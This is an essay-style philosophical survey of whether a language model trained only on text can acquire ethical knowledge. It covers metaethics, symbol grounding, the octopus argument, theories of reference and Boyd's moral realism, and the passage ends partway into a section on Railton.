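# Whether ethical knowledge can be acquired from text alone

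## What would it mean to learn ethics from text alone?

Whether ethical knowledge can come from text alone is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments mean, whether anything makes them true, and how anyone could know that they are. Philosophers have long argued over whether people learn right from wrong by reasoning, by observation or by feeling. A language model trained only on text is an unusual test case because it can discuss moral problems fluently, although no one has ever hurt or comforted it. If such a system could know that cruelty is wrong, then neither the senses nor feelings are necessary for that knowledge. If it could not, we would still need to explain what it lacks.

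### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. It does this by lowering the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −log *p* is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. This objective does not reward moral truth as such. After the words "The doctor lied to the dying man, which was", the model learns to give "wrong", "kind" and "a mistake" whatever probabilities best predict the writing in its training data.

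This phase produces a base model. Developers then shape how it answers in a second phase, post-training. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, Anthropic describes post-training meant to make the assistant behave in line with the values in the company's "constitution". It also mentions paid workers whose preferences between outputs help improve its models. The constitution is a long document about the character the company wants the model to have, and according to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, its content directly shapes the model's behaviour. So a finished model's talk about ethics comes from both human writing and deliberate instruction, and children also get both.

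Leading models no longer train on text alone. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video, though some of the audio and video was included as transcripts and captions. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same ranges for text and images and reports no audio or video. Some models come closer to training on text alone. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a page about a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists the data modality as text.

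A text-only system is trained only on written language, with no images, sound, body or feeling. This is partly an idealisation, but a useful one. If text is enough for learning ethics, images are not necessary, and if it is not enough, it is far from obvious that images would supply what is missing. A photograph of a hospital bed, for example, conveys more about the bed than about what it is like to be afraid in it.

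### One lie and four things to learn from it

A man has cancer and perhaps six weeks to live. He asks his doctor whether the scan showed anything serious. The doctor wants to spare him and says that it is only an inflammation and he will be home by summer. The man puts off a visit to his brother and dies without making it.

Someone who reads about this case might learn that many people condemn the lie. That is a fact about attitudes, and an anthropologist who thought all morality a delusion could establish it with a questionnaire. The reader might also learn the verdict, that the lie is wrong, or a general principle behind it, for instance that it is wrong to deceive a competent adult about something that is his to decide. Finally, the reader might learn why the principle holds, perhaps because such deception replaces the man's own choice about his last weeks with the doctor's.

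A fact about people's attitudes isn't ethical knowledge, though it may help someone acquire some. What people think is wrong can differ from what is wrong, and often has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* gives the example of homosexuality, which the dominant view in the United States and Europe held to be morally impure until recently. An accurate survey taken before or after that change would have correctly reported what people thought. Anyone who believes the earlier view was mistaken already accepts that people can condemn an act that isn't wrong.

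The verdict, the principle and the explanation do count as ethical knowledge, if anyone has any, but knowing each one requires different things. A person can get a verdict from a trusted friend without having any principle in mind. Philosophers disagree about whether verdicts or principles come first. *Metaethics* (Finlay, 2012) describes the dispute: some hold that we know general principles immediately and deduce verdicts from them, while others hold that we have intuitions about particular actions when we contemplate them and abstract the principles afterwards. Particularists deny that there are any true general principles, so they would drop the principle from the list and ask only why *this* lie was wrong. Knowing the explanation is the most demanding, because it requires moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is wrong well enough to judge the next case, such as that of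 a patient who asked beforehand never to hear bad news.

The usual starting point is that moral knowledge requires, roughly, a justified true moral belief. Someone who doubts that language models have beliefs can deny on that ground that they have moral knowledge, but the more interesting disagreements start once one grants that they might have beliefs. The account is only rough because a justified belief can be true by luck. *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a well-known example in which a driver sees what look like sheep in a field and concludes that there are sheep there. The animals are poodles, bred and clipped to fool people, but some real sheep are lying out of sight behind the boulders. The driver's belief is true and justified, yet most people deny that he knows. If a model gave the right verdict on the doctor only because it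 reproduced common opinion, and common opinion happened to be right, one could similarly suspect that the model was right by luck.

### Reason and experience

How a text-only system could gain justification for moral claims depends on whether those claims need a priori justification, which is independent of experience, or a posteriori justification, which depends on it. In *A priori*, Moser (2011) names mathematics as the standard source of a priori truths and the natural sciences as the standard source of a posteriori ones.

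The Stanford entry on a priori justification illustrates the contrast between a priori and a posteriori claims with fourteen pairs of examples. Reflection is enough to see that two plus two equals four. But arithmetic can't tell us whether two quarts of any liquid added to two quarts of any other make four quarts, and in fact two quarts of carbon tetrachloride and two of water combine to make less than four. Some of the pairs are moral. The entry classifies "Torturing people just for the fun of it is wrong" as a priori and "Torture often produces unreliable testimony" as a posteriori. A philosopher could dispute the classification of the moral claim, since not every deep or necessary truth is a priori. For example, water is necessarily H2O, but it took chemistry to discover that.

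Whether a text-only system's knowledge is a priori depends on what counts as "experience". If experience covered only the five senses, a belief taken from a science teacher, such as that the earth is the third planet from the sun, would absurdly count as a priori. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore widens the definition to include testimony, memory and introspection. On the narrow definition, every justified belief a text-only system had would be a priori, even one about the melting point of lead. On the wider definition, the system has second-hand evidence about the world, and most of what it takes from its training is a posteriori because it is testimony.

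A claim can be justified "independent of experience" even if people need experience to understand it. Nobody is born with the concept of a bachelor or a crow, so philosophers separate the experience someone needs to acquire the concepts in a claim from any further experience needed to check whether the claim is true. A priori justification requires none of this further experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* also applies the a priori/a posteriori distinction to concepts, defining an a posteriori concept as one that nobody can acquire without experience.

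A proof that moral principles are a priori would not show that a text-only system could know them. To see by reflection that it is wrong to deceive a dying man, the system would need the concepts of deceiving and dying. It is consistent to hold that the principle is a priori and that only creatures who have perceived or feared something ever acquire those concepts.

The a priori view does help the text-only system in other ways. By the usual convention, an argument with even one a posteriori premise counts as a posteriori. The verdict on this particular doctor is therefore a posteriori whatever the status of the principle, because someone has to find out that the man had six weeks and that the doctor knew it. But a written description can supply those facts. Descriptions are also enough for much of the testing of principles. A person may have a priori justification for believing that it is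 always wrong to punish the innocent, and then lose it by imagining, without ever witnessing, a case in which punishing one innocent man is the only way to stop villains from punishing him and many others.

### What there might be to know

All this assumes that there is ethical knowledge to acquire, which is disputed. According to *Moral knowledge* (Sayre-McCord, 1998), people doubt it because moral opinions are hard to justify and may express taste or preference instead of belief. Defenders of moral knowledge usually reply that moral opinions are much like opinions in fields such as mathematics, science and history.

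According to *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013), moral realists hold that people who make moral judgments purport to report moral facts, and that such facts exist, so some of the judgments are true. A stronger form of realism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* treats as the traditional one, adds that nobody's opinion makes these facts what they are. Ethical knowledge then means getting the facts right, with justification. If the facts don't depend on opinion, everyone could be mistaken about them at once, including every author whose work went into a training set.

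Realists disagree about what sort of facts moral facts are. Naturalists, such as utilitarians who identify moral obligation with producing happiness, hold that moral facts fit into the world that science describes. For a naturalist, knowing that the doctor's lie was wrong might be like knowing that a drug is harmful, and written reports of what happened to deceived patients and their families could be evidence for it. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are objective but that no science could accommodate them. Many non-naturalists think that people know moral truths by reflection or intuition, in which case a system's inability to perceive the world matters less than whether it can reflect.

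Expressivists think that a moral sentence expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. In an early, blunt version of this view, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer compared "Stealing money is wrong" to "Stealing money!!" said in a tone of disapproval. Taken strictly, his view leaves no ethical knowledge to acquire. More recent expressivists use a thin notion of truth, on which calling "the lie is wrong" true amounts to little more than repeating that the lie is wrong. This lets them speak of justified and true moral beliefs without supposing that such beliefs represent a moral reality. For them, asking whether a text-only system has ethical knowledge comes close to asking whether it can disapprove of anything, and disapproval seems harder to acquire from text than information is.

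Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments are attempts to state truths, but think they never succeed, much as an atheist thinks of claims about God. On this view, nobody can have ethical knowledge. A human reader could learn at most that people condemn the doctor, and a text-only system could learn that too.

Other views hold that moral facts exist but depend on us, as the price of a diamond does. In the crudest version, "wrong" just means "condemned by one's society", so a vast written record of what people condemn would be about the best possible evidence of what is wrong. The answer is therefore trivially no under error theory and very nearly trivially yes under this crude view. The question is most substantive for realists and the more sophisticated expressivists.

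### Two senses of "grounding"

Metaphysicians and language model researchers use "grounding" to mean unrelated things. Perceptual grounding is a connection, through the senses or action, between a system's words and the things they stand for. A nurse who has seen an ampoule of morphine and drawn up a dose has this grounding for the word "morphine". A text-only system has none by definition, which raises the symbol grounding problem of how symbols can mean anything to a system that connects them only to other symbols.

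The metaphysical ground of a fact is what makes it the case. If the lie is wrong because it takes from the man a decision that was his to make, then that is the metaphysical ground of its wrongness, even if nobody ever had a word for it. The nurse could have perceptual grounding for every ordinary word in the story and still not know what makes the lie wrong. The question about text is almost entirely whether the reverse can happen, so that a system with no perceptual grounding knows the metaphysical ground of a wrong.

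### Three ways it could fail

A text-only system might fail to learn ethics because its words lack meaning. If they connect only to other words, its sentence "the lie is wrong" may not be about lies or wrongness. This would be the most damaging failure, because the system would not even know that people condemn the lie. In its constitution, Anthropic predicts that Claude will think in human concepts by default, because people wrote so much of what it learned from. This is a prediction about how Claude will reason, and a sceptic about meaning would ask for an argument that a system acquires the concepts when it learns the words.

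Even if moral facts exist, a system that learns from text alone might lack evidence of them. If they are like the facts of chemistry, somebody has to have observed them, and the system must rely on the observers having written down what they saw honestly and in enough detail. If they are like the facts of mathematics, the system needs no observers, but it has to be able to reason its way to a principle and not merely repeat it. And if realists are right that opinion doesn't make an act wrong, a trillion words of opinion might be poor evidence of anything except people's attitudes.

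The last possible shortfall is in understanding. A system could have meaningful words and good evidence, and hold the correct verdict and even the principle behind it, without seeing why they are correct. On most subjects few people would mind, but ethics seems to be different. Wedgwood (2012), in *Moral epistemology*, observes that people rarely defer to others' moral judgments as they defer to experts on ordinary matters of fact. One explanation is that people want to see for themselves why an act is wrong, which even a reliable verdict doesn't show them. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as a consideration against realism, is that there may be no independent moral facts for anyone to be an expert in. A system that can only deliver verdicts lacks something worth having only if the first explanation is right, and even then it may have knowledge without understanding.

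## Can words learned only from other words refer to anything?

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. People seem to establish it partly by looking at things, handling them and pointing them out to each other. A text-only system can do none of this, so many people have concluded that its words, including "lie" and "wrong", refer to nothing.

### The dictionary and the octopus

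*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) discusses programs that store symbols and manipulate them by explicit rules. Such a program identifies a symbol only by its shape. A programmer can read the symbol "apple" as standing for apples, but that reading is in the programmer's head, and Harnad asked how it could belong to the program itself. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to.

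A dictionary helps people who already know some of the words. Someone who has met horses and donkeys can learn "mule" from a definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) asks how large this starting vocabulary has to be before definitions can supply the rest. A text-only system starts with no such vocabulary. Harnad's remedy was to build up from perception, so that the names of basic categories get their meaning from sensory representations, but a system without senses cannot do this. Even a person could not learn "wrong" directly this way, because wrongness has no characteristic look or sound. A child would have to build "wrong" out of words such as "hurt" and "take", which can be connected to perception.

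Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, rather than as a symbol of arbitrary shape. Training places tokens that occur in similar contexts close together. "Cruel" should end up nearer to "vicious" than to "purple". But nearness is another relation between words, so Harnad's question applies to vectors too.

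Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form (the marks or sounds of a language) "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, retell the parable that made the argument famous. Two castaways on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing of the surface taps the cable and gets steadily better at predicting their replies. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus will never grasp what the messages mean, however accurate its predictions become.

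The argument is roughly that the octopus receives only the form of the messages, and needs only the patterns among forms to predict the next one. Meaning connects a form with something that isn't a form, such as rain, a palm tree or what a castaway wants. If the patterns don't determine those connections, more listening cannot determine them either, because it only supplies more patterns. The octopus is hyper-intelligent so that nobody can blame its failure on stupidity. The argument therefore depends on whether the patterns determine the connections, which is easier to judge in a very small language.

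### Swapping two words

In a language with only two sentences, "blood is red" and "grass is green", swapping "red" and "green" is detectable because it produces "blood is green" and "grass is red", which aren't in the language. But swapping "blood" and "grass" as well restores the original sentences, so a learner who has only these sentences can't work out which colour word goes with which colour. Adding "cows eat grass" makes the double swap detectable, because it now produces "cows eat blood", which isn't in the language.

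The same test works for a language of any size. A text *s* occurs with probability *P*(*s*), and σ(*s*) is the same text after some swap of words. If *P*(σ(*s*)) = *P*(*s*) for every *s*, the swap doesn't change the statistics, and no learner could use text to tell the swapped words apart. English is so irregular that it probably has no swap of this kind. "Red" appears with words for blood, debt and stopping, while "green" appears with words for grass, envy and permission to go, and those words also differ in which other words they appear with.

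A model can tell two words apart without knowing what they stand for. Suppose someone swaps "red" and "green" in every document before training. The model treats each token only as an entry in a numbered list, so it learns the same things with two entries exchanged, and the average of −log *p* is unchanged. It has learned that a certain word goes with whatever cows eat. A sighted person could look at what cows eat, but the model has only other text about cows.

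A pattern is also too easy to match. The toy language describes a quarry as well as it describes a farm if "cows" stands for lorries, "eat" for carry, "grass" for gravel, "green" for grey, "blood" for soot and "red" for black. A bigger vocabulary would rule out the quarry, but it wouldn't explain why fitting a pattern should count as referring. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite philosophical work going back to Newman in 1928 that concludes that a match in structure is not enough to make one thing represent another.

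### What text-only models recover about colour and space

Several experiments have measured how much of the world's structure models pick up from text. The cleanest are several years old, because leading models now also train on images. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe three, including two from 2021. In one, Liétard and colleagues tried to work out GPS coordinates, and whether two countries share a border, from models' representations of cities and countries. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. In the other, Abdou and colleagues compared models' representations of colour terms with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look, and found that the two structures corresponded.

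Patel and Pavlick tested both domains in 2022. For colour, they showed models a few terms paired with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen (pure red is 255, 0, 0), and asked for the codes of other terms. For direction, they made small grids of text characters and paired the position of one special character with a word such as "left" or "northeast". GPT-3, the largest model they tested, did well on the colours. It also extended the direction words to new grids and to directions it had not seen paired with a position, which the smaller models could not do.

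GPT-3 still succeeded when the researchers rotated the grids, which bears directly on the swapping problem. If north, east, south and west all rotate by a quarter turn, the relations among them stay the same, so those relations can't determine which way is north. Patel and Pavlick's examples determined it by tying a few words to positions, and GPT-3 inferred the rest. It is unlikely to have memorised a rotated compass, so this is good evidence that it had learned the pattern. But the orientation came from the examples, so the result doesn't show whether text alone could have supplied one. Memorisation is a more plausible explanation for the colour result, because many web pages contain colour codes.

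Colours have a similar near-symmetry. If the hues are arranged in a circle, flipping it can swap red and green while leaving yellow and blue in place. Neighbouring hues remain neighbours, and orange lands on yellowish green. If text conveyed only how similar colours are to one another, "red" and "green" would be almost interchangeable. A learner would have to distinguish them mostly by what text says about coloured things, such as blood and grass.

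This kind of structure does not depend on any one vocabulary or sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière also report that Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images, and could fit precise linear mappings from one set of representations to the other. The representations of larger models converged more. This suggests that text-only training yields more than surface patterns peculiar to language. But Coelho Mollo and Millière say such results do "not quite" show that the models' representations refer, because matching structures are too easy to find for a match alone to amount to reference.

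They allow an exception for words like "and", "or" and "therefore", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions. A model that learns those relations has nothing further to connect the words to. Some moral words may be partly like this.

### Which end of the scale is "good"?

An act is permitted when it isn't obligatory to refrain from it, and obligatory when it isn't permitted to refrain from it. Swapping "permitted" and "obligatory" gives the same two definitions, so they can't separate the words. The words can be separated because whatever is obligatory is permitted, but many permitted acts, such as wearing a hat, are not obligatory. "Possible" and "necessary" are related in the same two ways, except that whatever is necessary happens, whereas people often fail to do what is obligatory. Ordinary arguments about what people must and may do contain all of this,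 so a text-only system should be able to learn it.

"Better" and "worse" are harder to tell apart by their logic. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, and the same holds for "worse". A is better than B exactly when B is worse than A. These rules would still hold if someone reversed every ranking, so they don't determine which end of the scale is the good one. In this respect, "better" and "worse" seem to be like red and green on the flipped circle, and the difference has to come from how people use the words.

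Some differences between how "good" and "bad" are used don't show which word is praise. English speakers write "good" more often than "bad", and they ask "How good is it?" as a neutral question, while "How bad is it?" assumes that something has gone wrong. The words that appear near "wrong", such as "injury", "theft", "apology" and "punishment", are more helpful. One could extend the swap to those words, as with blood and grass, by exchanging injury with healing, punishment with reward and pain with pleasure, but the larger swap soon fails. A wound takes a second to make and weeks to heal, so "injury" and "healing" can't change places. Nor can "choose" and "reject", because a diner with ten dishes on the menu usually picks one and leaves nine. When people explain a choice, they mostly say that the thing they chose was better, which helps show that "better" is praise.

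The connection with choice matters most because it links evaluative words to what people do. "I knew it was wrong and did it anyway" is a familiar confession, while "I knew it was right and did it anyway" needs a special explanation, perhaps that the act required some sacrifice from the speaker. A system that has read enough sentences of both kinds could work out that people tend to avoid what they call wrong and regard their failures to do so as lapses. It would then know which end of the scale is right and which is wrong, at least as a description of people.

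Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a purely predictive model treats symbols as members of a set with no order from good to bad, and that an agent can get such an order only through grounding. They give training on human preferences between answers as an example of how this might happen. But they are discussing motivation, which reference may not require. An anthropologist can discover which of two foreign words is the term of praise without coming to value what the speakers praise. If expressivists are right that calling an act wrong is a way of disapproving of it, the missing order matters much more, because a system that ranks nothing could not condemn anything itself, only report other people's condemnations.

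### Inheriting reference from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the system may not have to work out from text what words stand for. They start with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since it was Gödel who proved the theorem.

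Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about him is false. If a word referred to whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, because the belief is true of Gödel. It refers to Peano because Luke got the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. This theory is externalist, meaning that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen take it from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

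Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people there had encountered and used the word for. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "beech" still refers to beeches, partly because they defer to people who know the difference.

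On this view, the octopus argument wrongly assumes that the training data is bare form. Every word in the data has a history of use by people talking about things, whether or not the model has access to that history. The theory also accounts for the prankster case. A model trained on the swapped documents would be internally just like an ordinary one, but its word "green" would descend from people's talk about red things, so it would presumably refer to red. Twin Earth should lead us to expect this result, since there too the same beliefs went with different referents.

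A model can inherit reference only if it belongs to a community of speakers, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does. Language models are best at connections between words, so the objection that members must draw the usual inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", is weak. A stronger objection is that a speaker may need to intend to use a word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that children refer successfully without thinking about reference or speech communities, so any such intention must be very slight, and it would be unfair to demand more of a model. But they leave open whether models can have even that slight an intention.

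Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He becomes fluent and types "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy is talking about things outside the chamber. However, readers will naturally credit him with wishes and intentions because he is human. The example therefore shows that isolation doesn't rule out reference, but it doesn't settle the question about intentions.

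A model could plausibly inherit the reference of "doctor", "scan" and "lie" from the people who use those words. "Wrong" is harder, because people who can't recognise a beech can defer to botanists, but there is no agreed group of experts on wrongness. Mandelkern and Linzen also accept that a model might belong to many speech communities at once, which could make the reference of its words indeterminate. That would matter little for "beech" but a good deal for "honour", if a duellist and a modern reader use the word for different things. If the causes of a community's use of "wrong" fix what the word refers to, two communities could use it to condemn different acts without disagreeing, a possibility that philosophers discuss under the name Moral Twin Earth.

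Causal chains may also be unable to explain how moral words refer. Peano and water can cause people to talk about them, but many non-naturalists think that moral properties cause nothing. If they are right, the reference of "wrong" needs some other explanation, both for human speakers and for a model that learned the word from them.

Reference of this sort requires little knowledge. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a system could likewise refer to wrongness while being mistaken about nearly every wrong act.

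### Content inside the model

Mandelkern and Linzen ask only about the words a model outputs. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any of the model's internal states represent things in the world. They single out referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, from the several relations that researchers call "grounding". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

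Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate the question of reference from perceptual grounding. A device records everything people see, hear, feel and do, and a model is trained to predict the next moment of the recordings. The model would connect the word "apple" in rich detail with the look and weight of apples. But like a language model, it would learn only from records of people's dealings with the world. If learning only from records is what prevents a language model's words from referring, adding more senses to the records wouldn't solve the problem.

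The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, through a causal connection that may be long and indirect. It must also have acquired the function of carrying that information through a history of selection. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke has no such function. A state that has the function of tracking fire misrepresents if it occurs when there is no fire.

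Text-only models could meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of a chain of testimony, and a model is one more link in such a chain. The second condition is harder to meet because pre-training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on post-training. When human raters rank answers partly by whether they are true, internal states that help produce true answers persist because those answers match the world. By the same reasoning, a text-only model with this training might refer to things in the world while a model that only matches pictures to captions does not.

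More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone could be enough in narrow domains such as board games. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model only on lists of moves in Othello, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. Gomes and Shyam report that 99.99% of its moves were legal, compared with 6.71% for an untrained version. Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside the model, and altering it changed the model's moves accordingly. The position on the board determines which moves are legal, so tracking the position is a good way to predict them.

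The account gives less support to the idea that a model's moral words refer to right and wrong. What people write about right and wrong comes most directly from what they believe, so a state that tracks a writer's opinions would help a model predict moral text whether or not those opinions are correct. Post-training has a similar limitation, because raters who rank answers by harmlessness apply the developer's norms and their own judgment, whereas raters who check a date can often consult a record independent of their opinion. A state that persisted because it helped the model avoid raters' objections has, on the face of it, the function of tracking those objections. It would track wrongness too only if the objections were a response to wrongness.

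In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a related possibility, that models' representations may be partly or wholly "alien". A model might track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but categorise things differently from people. A mismatch about colours would show up as wrong colour codes. But a state that represented something close to wrongness, such as what a careful editor would cut, could match the human concept in all the familiar cases and differ from it only in new ones.

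### Knowing about things one has never met

Gomes and Shyam approach the octopus's case by asking what knowledge requires. They accept the usual definition of knowledge as justified true belief and deny that knowledge requires causal contact with the things known. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who counts any knowledge as evidence if someone successfully infers further knowledge from it. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Kepler inferred from Brahe's observations that they travel in ellipses, and Newton inferred the force law from Kepler's results. Kepler's results therefore counted as evidence for Newton's inference, even though Kepler had inferred them rather than observed them. People also forget their observations and keep what they learned, as when someone remembers the melting point of lead but not where they read it.

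Gomes and Shyam then ask how the octopus's access to the surface differs in kind from human access to viruses and quarks. Nobody perceives a quark, and physicists look mostly at numbers and graphs on screens. Gomes and Shyam think the octopus might come to know what is happening on the islands if the castaways report enough about them.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all evidence must be perceptual, but it doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller, because Newton understood what Kepler had written. Someone can gain knowledge by inference from "planets travel in ellipses" only if they grasp that the sentence is about planets, and according to the octopus argument, a system trained only on text can't grasp that. Physicists who study quarks also describe them in a language whose other words they learned partly by seeing and doing. The reply needs support from something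 like inherited reference, and with that support it shows how a system could go on to acquire knowledge from text.

Gomes and Shyam also make a weaker argument. AI systems have supplied information about chess and protein folding that people then used to learn more, and Gomes and Shyam conclude that this information was knowledge and that the systems possess a form of it. But people also use information from a thermometer as evidence, and hardly anyone would say that a thermometer knows anything. The more promising part of their case is that training and post-training may connect facts with a model's belief-like states reliably enough to justify those states. For moral claims, that would require a reliable connection with moral facts, and reliability about dates or protein shapes is no evidence of one.

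They limit their conclusion to knowledge that one can state in sentences, and allow that a model may lack know-how and knowledge that comes with having a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly treat access to the world as a matter of degree. They hold that text conveys a good deal about the world, but much less than a full record of someone's sensations and movements would. Text conveys relations and inferences well, but much less about how things look, feel or smell.

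Moral words fall on both sides of this divide. "Promise", "owe", "consent" and "permitted" get most of their meaning from their implications, such as who may now complain and what would release the promiser. A system could learn a great deal of that from novels and court reports. "Cruel" depends on "pain", and a reader who knew only that pain is what people avoid, complain about and take pills for would know the word's role but perhaps not what pain is like. "Wrong" has no sensory features of its own, so it depends on whichever of these words explain the wrong in question. If the doctor's lie was wrong because it took a decision away from the man who was entitled to make it, text conveys nearly every word of the explanation well. If it was wrong because of the grief his brother felt on hearing that he might have come, the explanation depends on a word for an experience. The natural evidence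 on how much someone can learn about an experience they have never had comes from people who lack a sense.

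## Is ethical knowledge like empirical knowledge of natural kinds?

Even if a text-only system's moral words do refer to right and wrong, it could still lack evidence for anything it says about them. How much that matters depends on where moral evidence comes from. Some naturalists think goodness is something like water, a real thing whose nature people can discover only by investigating the world. That seems to leave a system that can't investigate the world with no more access to ethics than to chemistry, although most people who know that water is H2O learned it by reading or being told, without testing any water themselves.

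### How "water" came to refer to H2O

People talked about water long before anyone knew any chemistry. According to Kripke and Putnam, early speakers attached the word "water" to samples of the liquid around them, and it applied to anything with the same internal structure as those samples, whatever that structure turned out to be. Since the samples were H2O, the word referred to H2O all along, just as it referred to XYZ on Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth, where the samples were XYZ. Kripke and Putnam rejected the theory that "water" was short for a description, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain".

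*The World is Not Enough* (Howard and Laskowski 2021) breaks Kripke's theory into three claims. The meaning of a natural-kind term is simply the kind it refers to. An initial "baptism" of a sample settles which kind that is. The term refers to that kind in every possible world where the kind exists. This is how water can be necessarily H2O even though chemists had to discover that it is.

The theory became important in ethics because it offered a reply to G. E. Moore. Moore argued that goodness is not a natural property because, whatever natural property an act has, one can still sensibly ask whether the act is good. By contrast, anyone who understands the question "Bill is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" already knows the answer. But the same reasoning would wrongly imply that being water is different from being H2O. Someone ignorant of chemistry can sensibly ask whether a glass of H2O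 is water, even though being water is the same thing as being H2O. Likewise, "It makes people happy, but is it good?" might seem open only because nobody has finished finding out what goodness is.

### What regulates the word "good"

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) applied this idea to moral language. He replaced the single baptism with a process that continues for as long as people use the word. Roughly, a term refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include procedures for recognising easy cases, the passing on of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. Boyd says that the kind then "regulates" the use of the term. Speakers can make serious errors and still refer to the kind. For example, Boyd holds that Newtonians were talking about mass and energy even though they were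 badly wrong about space and time.

Boyd models goodness on health, which, unlike water, has no defining formula. The features of a healthy body tend to occur together because they support one another or because some underlying process maintains them. Boyd calls this a homeostatic property cluster, and his standard example is a biological species. He proposes that moral goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs. These needs probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, artistic and intellectual expression, and physical recreation. In moderation, these goods reinforce one another, and arrangements such as democracy, mutual respect and access to education help hold them together. An act is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or the mechanisms that unite them.

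The doctor's lie does badly by this measure because it deprived the dying man of control over his last weeks and a visit to his brother. Researchers could study whether such lies also erode trust between patients and doctors. Not every question will have an answer, though. Boyd expects that some acts will be neither good nor not good, however much people learn, just as some populations are intermediate between two species and belong clearly to neither.

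Which goods belong to the cluster is an empirical question, and Boyd thinks history has supplied much of the evidence through unplanned experiments. People could not explore how much they needed art until some societies gave at least some classes the leisure to make and enjoy it. He says people could see the full moral peculiarity of slavery only after the first limited democracies. He thinks observation plays the same role in moral reasoning as it does in science, and he includes introspection and the sympathetic observation of other people. Moral intuitions are trained judgments, like an experienced physicist's feel for a problem, and they are only as reliable as the background beliefs that shaped them.

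One worry is that people who test new moral opinions against old ones will merely make their prejudices consistent. Boyd replies that scientists also rely on existing theories when they design experiments and interpret the results. This works if their starting theories are close enough to the truth. Seventeenth-century chemists guessed that matter consists of tiny particles, and they were lucky to be roughly right. Boyd thinks people needed less luck in ethics, since evolution probably equipped them to recognise many of their own and other people's basic needs. A text-only system lacks this evolved ability, though it learned from the writing of people who had it.

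Boyd claims only that this view is plausible, and he admits that it rests on optimistic assumptions about human beings. The most important is that human goods tend to support one another. If friendship and control over one's own life usually conflicted, there might be no single cluster for "good" to refer to. Other philosophers, including Kit Fine, reject naturalism for reasons unrelated to psychology.

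### Learning morality by predicting people

Boyd describes how a civilisation might acquire moral knowledge over centuries. Peter Railton, another naturalist, asks how a single learner might acquire it, and in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) he looks at infants. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he had complained that even philosophers not inclined to scepticism about science found scepticism about morality irresistible.

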